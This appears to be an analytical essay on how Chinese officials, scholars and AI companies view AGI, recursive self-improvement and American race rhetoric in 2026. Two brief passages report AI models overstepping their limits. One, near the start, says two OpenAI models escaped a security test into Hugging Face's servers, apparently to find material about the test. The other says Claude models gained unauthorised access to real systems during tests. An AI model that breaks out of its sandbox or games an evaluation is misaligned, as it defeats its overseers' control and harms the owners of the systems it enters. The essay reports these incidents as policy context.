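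A week later, the same website published another commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026). It followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong blamed the incident on lax American policy and wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but insisted that the answer was not to stop developing or using AI.

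Other official writers sound different. In the June *Hongqi Wengao* essays, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a "production tool" without consciousness or values, and treats panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to bad strategy. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September naming six main risks from AI. According to Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, one was a threat to the political regime. Thorbecke (2026), *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, says that Chen put social instability from faked videos and propaganda at the top and did not mention human extinction.

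The November article therefore looks like one serious opinion inside the Party, published in an unusually prominent place. Two weeks later, a *People's Daily* article by Zhang (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), treated loss of control mainly as a matter for regulation. Zhang, who heads a provincial research academy, wanted safety requirements at every stage from training to retirement, and people ready to take over from high-risk systems. If the Party had adopted a new line on human survival in mid-November, Zhang would have been an obvious person to repeat it.

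Fear of losing control of AI gives leaders a reason to pause. But a leader who fears an intelligence explosion already believes that AI might become overwhelmingly powerful, which is a large part of the belief that the first to AGI wins everything. If that leader became confident that China could keep control, the fear would turn into a motive for racing.

### What stays hidden

Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Analysts can look for similar silences in Chinese AI research, and CSET recommended a national programme to monitor foreign science for similar reasons. A secret effort to build AGI would probably also need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But the state could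 take over a company's existing data centre and researchers without building anything new, and the company might keep publishing its less important work.

The beliefs of Chinese leaders are even harder to observe. Outsiders know what was said at a Politburo session mainly from official summaries and from extracts that *Qiushi* may print months later. The journal printed Xi's April 2026 speech on basic research in September. If he had told the Politburo in 2025 that the first country to reach AGI would rule all the others, the public summary might have contained nothing stronger than a call to move early and win the advantage. He could have used the same words if he thought AGI was an American fantasy.

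## What Chinese AI companies are aiming for

A Chinese company can try to build AGI without instruction from Beijing, just as OpenAI did without instruction from Washington. By 2026, leaders of at least four Chinese companies besides DeepSeek had named AGI or superintelligence as a goal, and several were talking about using AI to build it. Western observers had long treated DeepSeek as the only Chinese company trying to build AGI.

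### What company leaders have said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been the most consistent about aiming for AGI. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would explore the essence of AGI, according to *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024, but Liang told an interviewer that selling cloud services was not the goal. "Our aim is still to achieve AGI," he said (reprinted in The Star's *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?*, 2025).

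A much fuller account of Liang's thinking leaked in July 2026, when someone posted an apparent transcript of an investor meeting on the Chinese internet. The four-hour online meeting had taken place two months earlier, while Liang was raising DeepSeek's first outside money. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* gives part of the transcript in English, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that it is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek paused a second funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. That doesn't show the transcript is genuine, since an inaccurate one might also have frustrated him. But Bloomberg had separately reported that he promised investors he would pursue AGI, so the transcript's main point is probably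 right.

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own use. Each one should help the researchers develop the next one faster, and "that's the fastest route to AGI". For now the models can only do this alongside people, because they lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, as an employee does on the job. Liang admits that nobody has found a method that works, but he thinks general intelligence will come easily once somebody does. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, a gradual version of recursive self-improvement with no single moment at which AGI arrives.

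Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai, has said similar things openly. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff about a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training", and "extreme safety governance". In September, Yicai reported, Tang wrote that a small loop was already running. An agent based on one Zhipu model had done most of the work of adapting another to run on Chinese chips, which took two weeks and more than tripled that model's throughput. Tasks like this could serve as training material for the agent's successors. Tang said full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but by November he was calling it a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make human oversight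 harder. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports both remarks.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty but only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Wu thinks AI cannot keep improving on a fixed stock of data, which contains only what people have already expressed. He expects AI to learn from acting in the physical world, and eventually to improve its own training data and redesign itself.

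Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist in December 2025 (Caixin, *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI*, 2026). At a company conference in June, Yao said the most important thing now was to build a "long-term, AGI-based organization in China", and that "we aren't doing enough frontier exploration in China today", according to the translation in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*. The next month, Tencent released Hyra-1.0, a research agent for what it called recursive self-improvement. 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent for scientific and engineering problems where performance is measurable, which is much narrower than an AI that builds its own successor.

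In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian warns that AGI is often just a business buzzword in China, pointing to Shanghai's "AGI Bar", whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) is another example. It defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce ideas as original as the theory of relativity, which is closer to what most people would call superintelligence. It also gives shareholders a formula in which "AGI Commercial Value" equals the upper limit of a model's intelligence multiplied by how much customers use it.

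Liang's statements are harder to dismiss because he has backed them with his own money. He contributed 20 billion yuan to the 2026 round, about two-fifths of the total. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he also told investors DeepSeek had deliberately left many of its products unimproved and had once considered closing its consumer services. A founder who only wanted a successful chatbot company would be unlikely to run it this way. Tencent's spending is more ambiguous. Longport reports that the company planned to at least double its 2026 investment in its main model and new AI products, but a company that only wanted better products would do the same.

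### What they can afford

DeepSeek's first round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). At the meeting in May, one investor suggested that the world's leading AI companies might each be investing on the scale of $100 billion. DeepSeek's entire round would be about 7 per cent of that. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. Alibaba, which can afford far more, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. These figures cover different things, such as research and construction, but the American companies are spending so much more that this hardly matters.

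Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of a meeting at which Liang told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He also attributed the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. According to them, the company had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it only recently delivered. American companies were already building clusters of 100,000 chips in 2025.

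The shortage limits how big a model DeepSeek can train. Liang said the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, the numbers a model uses at each step, while the most advanced Chinese models have tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new money on compute.

Zhipu has more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, apparently far more than DeepSeek, but it uses them mainly for inference (answering users' requests). It says the chips' limited memory was the main technical obstacle. Training a leading model is more demanding than inference, so the number of chips alone is a poor guide to how close a company is to AGI.

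Executives at other Chinese companies have been just as frank. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes AGI-Next, a Beijing summit where Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing power was 10 to 100 times greater than China's. According to Stellar Moments, he gave a Chinese company a 20 per cent chance of being the world's most advanced in three to five years. Yao, on the same panel, called the chance "quite high".

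### How far behind they are

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, but estimates of the gap differ a lot. Graylin put it at two or three months. Anthropic said in May that it was at least several months, and in the same month Liang apparently told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind.

Each estimate supports an argument its source was making. Graylin wants to show that chip controls have failed, and Anthropic wants tighter controls to protect a lead it considers real but fragile. Liang was explaining why DeepSeek needed money for chips, though a founder seeking investment has little reason to exaggerate how far behind he is. He was also talking about his own company, and other Chinese companies may not be as far behind.

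Test scores support the shorter estimates. Zhipu says its models' score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 32 to 60 in about 11 months. It also reports beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. But Yao complained in June that people in China love to game leaderboards, and Tang said at the January summit that the real gap might be growing.

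Several months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models that anyone can use. That estimate may be too low for a race to AGI, where the most important model is the one a laboratory uses for its own research. Public tests don't cover that model if the company hasn't released it. They are also little help in judging who can afford to build the next generation of models.

### A slower road through the physical world

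Many of the Chinese scientists Qian writes about expect AGI to come from AI interacting with the physical world rather than from software improving itself. They call this embodied AI, which usually means robots.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described how this could work. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images. They then give it hands and feet, and a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The machine acts, compares the result with its goal, and uses the difference to change itself. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects three stages: models that interact with people, agents that act in a virtual world, and machines that act in the physical one. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that developers in Wuhan also hope AGI will emerge from feeding systems information about the whole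 of human activity.

Progress of this kind would probably be slow. A program can attempt a million coding problems overnight, but a robot learning to fold shirts can only practice as fast as it can physically fold them. Qian thinks Chinese researchers believe in this approach partly because it relies less on advanced chips, and China has plenty of factories and robots but not enough of those chips. She thinks Americans likewise expect AGI to come from using chips partly because they have them.

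Her description doesn't fit DeepSeek well, as she partly acknowledges. Liang told investors that robots would come last, and he considers world models irrelevant to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He expects self-improving AI to work out later how to control a body. Zhipu's chief executive talks about hands and feet, but the company's working loop is also made of software.

Qian also found Chinese organisations doing much the same work as American laboratories without calling it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. By September some researchers were using the American term. CNA's *Chinese researchers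 map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that a group from leading universities and technology companies published a plan called "The Last AI Built by Humans".

Kyle Chan focuses on what the companies are doing now. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that scarce resources and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers into other races. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, these races are over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. The summary contrasts them with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are putting into data centres in pursuit of AGI.

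Zhipu's accounts support Chan's view. Pay-per-use services brought in 86.5 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and in August it released a model that it says outperforms an earlier one at a tenth of the price. But a company that wants AGI and has few chips also needs to be efficient. DeepSeek says it gets results comparable to those of American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, and it would need that efficiency whether it was pursuing AGI or cheap chatbots. Chan is probably right about how Chinese companies compete, but that doesn't show what they would do with more chips.

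### Whose idea it was

The dates mostly rule out American race rhetoric as the cause of these ambitions to build AGI. High-Flyer announced its interest more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay and Altman's *Washington Post* piece. Zhipu traces its models back to the Wudao series, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades earlier. ChatGPT may well have encouraged Liang, since High-Flyer's announcement came five months after its release, but being inspired by a rival's product is different from believing a rival's warnings about China.

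The recent enthusiasm for recursive self-improvement looks more American in origin. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was getting closer to it, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap. Tencent's research agent and Zhipu's plan for self-training both followed in July. Yao had worked on agents at OpenAI before he brought that experience to Tencent.

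Still, Liang had explained his version to investors in May, and MiniMax had published its coding figure in February. Programming agents were getting better everywhere, and any software company would want to use them on its own work. Most likely, Chinese companies wanted AGI for their own reasons, and American progress helped convince them that AI could help build it. Neither requires them to believe that the winner will rule the country that comes second.

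Chorzempa, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calls himself "an outlier" for thinking that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. He told Thompson that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says its goals are AGI and globalisation, and that other companies talk about recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. The statements since May make his view look less unusual. But he also says these companies see themselves as fast followers, and think they can use the results of American work on the hard problems of alignment and security.

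DeepSeek's target fits this description. According to the minutes, it wants to cut its lag behind the American leaders to between three and six months. That would be remarkable given its resources, but a company that believed the first to reach AGI would dominate everyone else could not be content to stay behind. ChinaTalk says that Liang doesn't sound as if he is racing against time, and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. He may just be realistic, and might aim for first place if he had the chips.

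Following American companies could also get harder. A Chinese company can study an American model once it is on sale, or train on its outputs, but there will be much less to copy if American laboratories begin to keep their best models for their own research. Relying on others for safety is also risky, because a method for controlling an American model may not work on a Chinese one with a different design. Zhipu, at least, plans its own safety work, including research into how models reach their decisions.

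A company that is behind can put pressure on the leader even if it doesn't want to win. Amodei's rule is that a slowdown must not last longer than the lead. If DeepSeek came within three months of the leading American companies, that rule would leave American companies at most three months for extra safety work.

### Companies and the state

Some Chinese laboratories do want to build AGI, so part of the American companies' story is true. But these laboratories' ambitions don't by themselves show that China has a national AGI programme. OpenAI worked towards AGI for years before the US government took much interest, and few people would have called that an American national programme.

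The Chinese state has a stake in DeepSeek through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for supporting the industry, which joined the company's first funding round along with Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang nevertheless told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk interprets this as reassurance that he would manage their money carefully, but points out that the Party could still force a small company to do what it wants.

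Liang also complained that Chinese resources were spread thin across far too many companies building foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend. By his count, American resources are concentrated in only about three such companies. He expects competition to leave three or four in China. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have good reason to merge the Chinese companies now. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

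The companies and scientists could still change the government's mind. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world. Qian says state-backed laboratories present research on AGI as part of AI Plus, and that their ideas are gradually gaining influence in Beijing, which she calls "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". If China's leaders did decide to race, they could give DeepSeek the chips it lacks and tell its competitors to help it.

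## How Chinese officials, scholars and companies answered

American talk about AI can push China's leaders into a race directly only if they hear it and believe it. People close to them certainly hear it. In 2026 Chinese ministries, state newspapers and universities all replied to American AI companies, sometimes within a day. Most of the replies protest that the American claims are false or hostile. Others counter that China shares its AI with the world while America hoards its own. Critics of race rhetoric predict a different reply, a call for China to match the American effort to build AGI. Only such a call would suggest that the rhetoric is having the effect they fear.

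### Close readers

Chinese scholars follow Amodei closely. He published his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 11 June 2026, and four days later the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). In between, the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the Fudan researchers read the essay alongside that order.

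The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance also studied an Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, and noted the proposal's "strict limitations". Its analysis repeated Anthropic's figures for how fast AI was improving. In March 2024 models could handle only tasks of about four minutes, while later ones managed tasks of up to 12 hours. These figures might do more than any warning about Beijing to persuade a Chinese reader that AGI is close, even though they are not about China.

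Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, opened an August commentary on Anthropic with lines from Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", including his prediction that AI's achievements would move many people to tears.

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing for talks with Xi. Liang Yilian and Hu Dingkun (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that it advised Washington to get tougher when it could have advocated dialogue. Their article ran in English in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. It is good evidence of what the newspaper wanted foreigners to think of Anthropic, but it reveals little about the ministry's plans for AGI.

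### What the ministries answered first

The Chinese government directed its strongest words in 2026 at the US government. In April, when a reporter asked about an American accusation concerning AI laboratories' intellectual property, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

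In early September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Two Chinese ministries replied on 9 September. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said she had not read the reports, but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

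In a more detailed response, the Commerce Ministry said that distillation was a normal technique, that some American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models, and that the accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. The ministry can carry out such a threat because it runs China's export controls. But it threatened to retaliate only if the United States acted first, and its statement does not commit China to building more powerful AI sooner.

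### The reply to Amodei's September essay

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, which also asked for tighter restrictions on China. *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, replied the next day. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aimed at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") reprints the Chinese text of the reply.

The article says that Amodei's proposal looks at first like a campaign against *neijuan*, a Chinese word for competition so exhausting that nobody gains from it. It accepts that AI brings real dangers, including loss of control, and that all of humanity shares them. Under Amodei's plan, it says, America would first hold China back to open up a gap and only then negotiate, on conditions, about slowing down together. It lists the plan's chip restrictions, crackdown on distillation and measures against theft of model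 weights, and compares them to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals with friendly countries. The article calls it a delusion to try to contain China while talking about global safety, arguing that China is too big and too open a supplier of AI for anyone to leave out.

Much of this fairly describes what Amodei wrote. But the paper also accused him of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (as translated in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). That is unfair, since Amodei had written that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

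The article warns that shutting China out would make mistakes and loss of control more likely everywhere. It does not suggest that China should spend more on AI, concentrate its chips or get to AGI first.

*Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* group and is more combative than its parent. It could not publish a line the Party had forbidden, and *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee, reprinted what it said about Amodei. Its coverage is therefore a good guide to what the Party allows Chinese readers to be told about him. It doesn't announce policy, though, and foreign reporters often quote it because it is blunter than officials.

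Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published his essay on AI risks that Sunday. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) interprets the phrase as a reference to the United States. Chen is far more powerful than any newspaper editor, but he had probably finished writing before Amodei's essay appeared, so his complaint is better evidence of a settled view of America than of a reaction to Anthropic.

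Guo, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, told a regular press briefing on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that all countries should promote the open development of AI "for good and for all". This is the most authoritative of the replies because Guo speaks for the Chinese government, but it is also one of the least informative. He was answering a reporter's question, his ministry doesn't decide how much compute China builds, and he did not discuss whether AI could give one country lasting dominance.

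It isn't clear what Guo meant by fear-mongering. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents the remark as a response to three American executives who wanted to slow AI down, one of whom had also called a Chinese lead dangerous. The Associated Press says the question was about Amodei's essay. If Guo meant only the warnings about China, his answer was an ordinary diplomatic protest, but if he also meant the warnings about AI itself, it is hard to reconcile with the article *Qiushi* ran two months later about threats to human survival.

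### Amodei as a salesman

On the same Monday, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) explained Amodei's motives more fully to English readers. The newspaper had counted 12 mentions of China in his essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless", and thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain by making AI look mysterious and dangerous. Once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

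American critics of race rhetoric say much the same. *Global Times* quotes the BBC and *The Atlantic* on the suspicion that Amodei's warnings are marketing, and an American investor who thought Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic. The critics may not have wanted this, but the argument that AI companies exaggerate for profit can be used to dismiss what they say about losing control of AI as easily as what they say about China. Liu did add that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

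*Global Times* also reported Amodei's claim that his measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. A Chinese reader who believed him might well conclude that China had three to five years to catch up. Critics say talk of a race leads directly to one through reactions like this. None of the experts in the article reacted that way, and they instead treated the claim as part of a sales pitch or as proof that Americans wanted to contain China.

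### Slowing down and speeding up as one policy

American politicians soon rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge. Chinese state media could have presented this as a quarrel between Americans who wanted to race and others who had doubts.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* article of 16 September, Qi (2026) presented both sides of the US debate over slowing AI development as trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that officials wanted to preserve American hegemony, while companies wanted their competitors to stand still. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had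 not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, said Americans expect a country that gets ahead to push them down because they would do the same.

They have a point, because Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead. But the two men disagree about whether AI companies should slow down. Ma's prediction has also not held up completely, since Anthropic postponed a major training run two months later.

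If China's leaders see things as Qi's experts do, softer American language would achieve less than the critics hope. In the two-player game described earlier, an American call for restraint should make Beijing more willing to hold back. But these commentators gave Amodei no credit for calling for restraint, because the same essay asked for restrictions on China. Another aggressive speech would also do little extra damage, since they already assume the worst.

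Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told *Global Times* that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety was "in danger of being pushed aside" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He expected a winner-takes-all approach to make common rules harder to write. Chen supports his view by citing Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during security tests.

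These articles deserve less weight than their number might suggest, because *Global Times* chooses whom to call, and Ma appears in both Qi's article and Chen's. They show what line the paper was taking that week, and that academics and analysts were willing to support it. They provide very little evidence of what the Politburo thought.

### The alternative China offers

Chinese officials respond to the claim that America must win the AI race by saying that AI should belong to everyone and that China is the country offering to share it. They rarely say that China must win. In the dispute over distillation, the Commerce Ministry noted that companies anywhere, including in America, could use China's open models. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, China's ambassador Jia Guide promoted Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and described China as a pioneer in helping other countries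 develop their own AI capabilities. According to ABC News, Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among the countries of the Global South.

Even the word "race" can serve this purpose. Before Trump's visit in May, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, proposed a "race to the top" on safety, in which the two countries would "check brakes before setting off". This account comes from *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion at the time of the visit.

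People outside government tell this story too. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, by Marianne Lu, introduces an article from *Beijing Cultural Review*, a magazine that liberal intellectuals read. The article contrasts DeepSeek's rise with a world long dominated by American monopolies. Jeffrey Ding, who edits the newsletter that published Lu's piece, finds some of the comparisons too crude and has warned that Chinese thinkers often misread American technology strategy.

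American executives bear little of the blame for this counter-narrative. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before Altman's *Washington Post* piece or Amodei's entente proposal, and Beijing has presented itself as the champion of poorer countries for decades. The counter-narrative is also about competing for customers and influence, which a country can do without AGI. But that competition still gives China a reason to stay near the frontier, because few developers will build on a free model that is far worse than the paid ones.

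Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan and deputy director of the centre that analysed Amodei's June essay, argues that a US ban on Chinese models could turn China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a contest over a worldwide system of open ones. She believes this is what Washington fears most, she says in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site Guancha.cn. Such a contest would be a real reaction to American hostility, but it would differ from a race to AGI.

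### Scholars who want to keep talking

Some Chinese replies come from scholars who take part in unofficial talks with Americans. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work at a Tsinghua University centre that has held 14 rounds of discussion on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao writes that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She says treating China only as a rival "may generate domestic political consensus" but leaves less room for practical work on shared dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sun suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

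Cai describes what amounts to a security dilemma, arguing that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they agree on common guardrails. But she wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into safety rules that the United States had defined alone.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published just before Amodei's essay, gave examples of how each country's actions feed the other's suspicion. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied them, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Meanwhile, a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao asked both governments to moderate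 narratives that treat every advance in AI as a move in a rivalry, and to avoid new sanctions just before talks. She also criticised Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from a renewed dialogue, which left Americans to set much of the agenda.

Ten days later, *Global Times* quoted Xiao as saying that cheap, open Chinese models were threatening Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. The newspaper chose which of her remarks to print and may have left out kinder ones. Still, even Xiao, one of the Chinese scholars most willing to work with Americans on safety, saw commercial self-interest in the essay. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, says the difficulty for Beijing is working out what cooperation would look like when America wants China's help with safety but restricts its compute.

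These scholars write much more about how race rhetoric affects Washington and diplomacy than about how it affects debate inside China. Xiao comes closest to addressing debate in China when she asks for places where researchers from both countries can disagree openly without political or professional consequences, but she doesn't say which country's researchers have more to fear. The scholars may write less about China because of what is safe to publish, since an academic in Beijing can criticise American hawks much more freely than Chinese ones. According to the newsletter that surveyed Chinese opinion in May, such experts help shape the debate at home but do not state official policy.

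### Whether anyone called for China to match America

Ma Jihua said that China's progress in AI "will not be constrained by the US", which is a promise to carry on. A call to race would include something more, such as a demand for a national AGI programme or a plan to pool the country's chips.

Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua report, writes that AGI could reshape the balance of power between countries, and that it "appears increasingly inadequate" to leave its development to companies while the state merely supports or regulates them. An official who agreed with him might well give the government a larger part in building AGI. But his reasons are that AGI is extremely uncertain, very expensive and likely to affect everyone, and an official could accept all of them without knowing what Amodei has said.

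Cai's advice on responding to American pressure weighs against a crash programme. She told Guancha.cn that pressure might eventually make Chinese AI stronger, but that this was "not automatic". The pressure would first raise costs, then encourage Chinese substitutes, and might lead to a leap in capability only after a long time. She thought the gap with America could become permanent if China built the same things several times over or settled for poor substitutes.

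The near absence of calls to match is some evidence against the critics' prediction, but less than it might seem. The Chinese government tells poorer countries that AI should benefit everyone, so it could hardly announce that it means to reach AGI first. Its English-language statements are especially unlikely to reveal such a plan, because Beijing writes them for foreigners. The Chinese text of the "Cold War" article is better evidence, because it was written for readers at home, whom the paper could have urged to work harder or prepare for a technological war.

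### The companies' silence

Chinese AI companies have said very little in public about the role Americans give them. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled, and Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories in 2026 of copying its models. Liang Wenfeng's reported remark that the government wouldn't give him a cent would be a good answer to OpenAI, but he made it to investors. When the US agencies named six companies in September, the companies' most prominent defenders were the two ministries. This probably reinforced American suspicions that the companies and the state are one, although the US government also defends its technology companies against foreign governments.

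The companies may have decided that arguing publicly could only lose them foreign customers or invite sanctions. Alibaba did ban Claude, but it was responding to a security warning, not to anything Anthropic had said about China.

On 13 September, after DeepSeek released a new model, one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, published a personal blog post that went viral. Irene Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI models efficiently, and he expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. He keeps going because other companies would make his skills obsolete even if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He was describing a race between companies, and an engineer in California could say the same.

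Liu then wrote that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, the result would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which he hopes can prevent that outcome by making powerful AI cheap and open to everyone. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

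Liu's argument is very close to the American one, with the sides reversed. He believes that the wrong people might get AGI first, that this would be a catastrophe, and that he should therefore help someone else build it. Critics of race rhetoric fear that it will create this belief in China. But Liu is only one engineer, and the enemy he names is a company, not the United States. The timing also doesn't prove that Amodei provoked him. The post came out a day after the essay, but it also followed a product launch, and Anthropic had been calling for restrictions on China for years.

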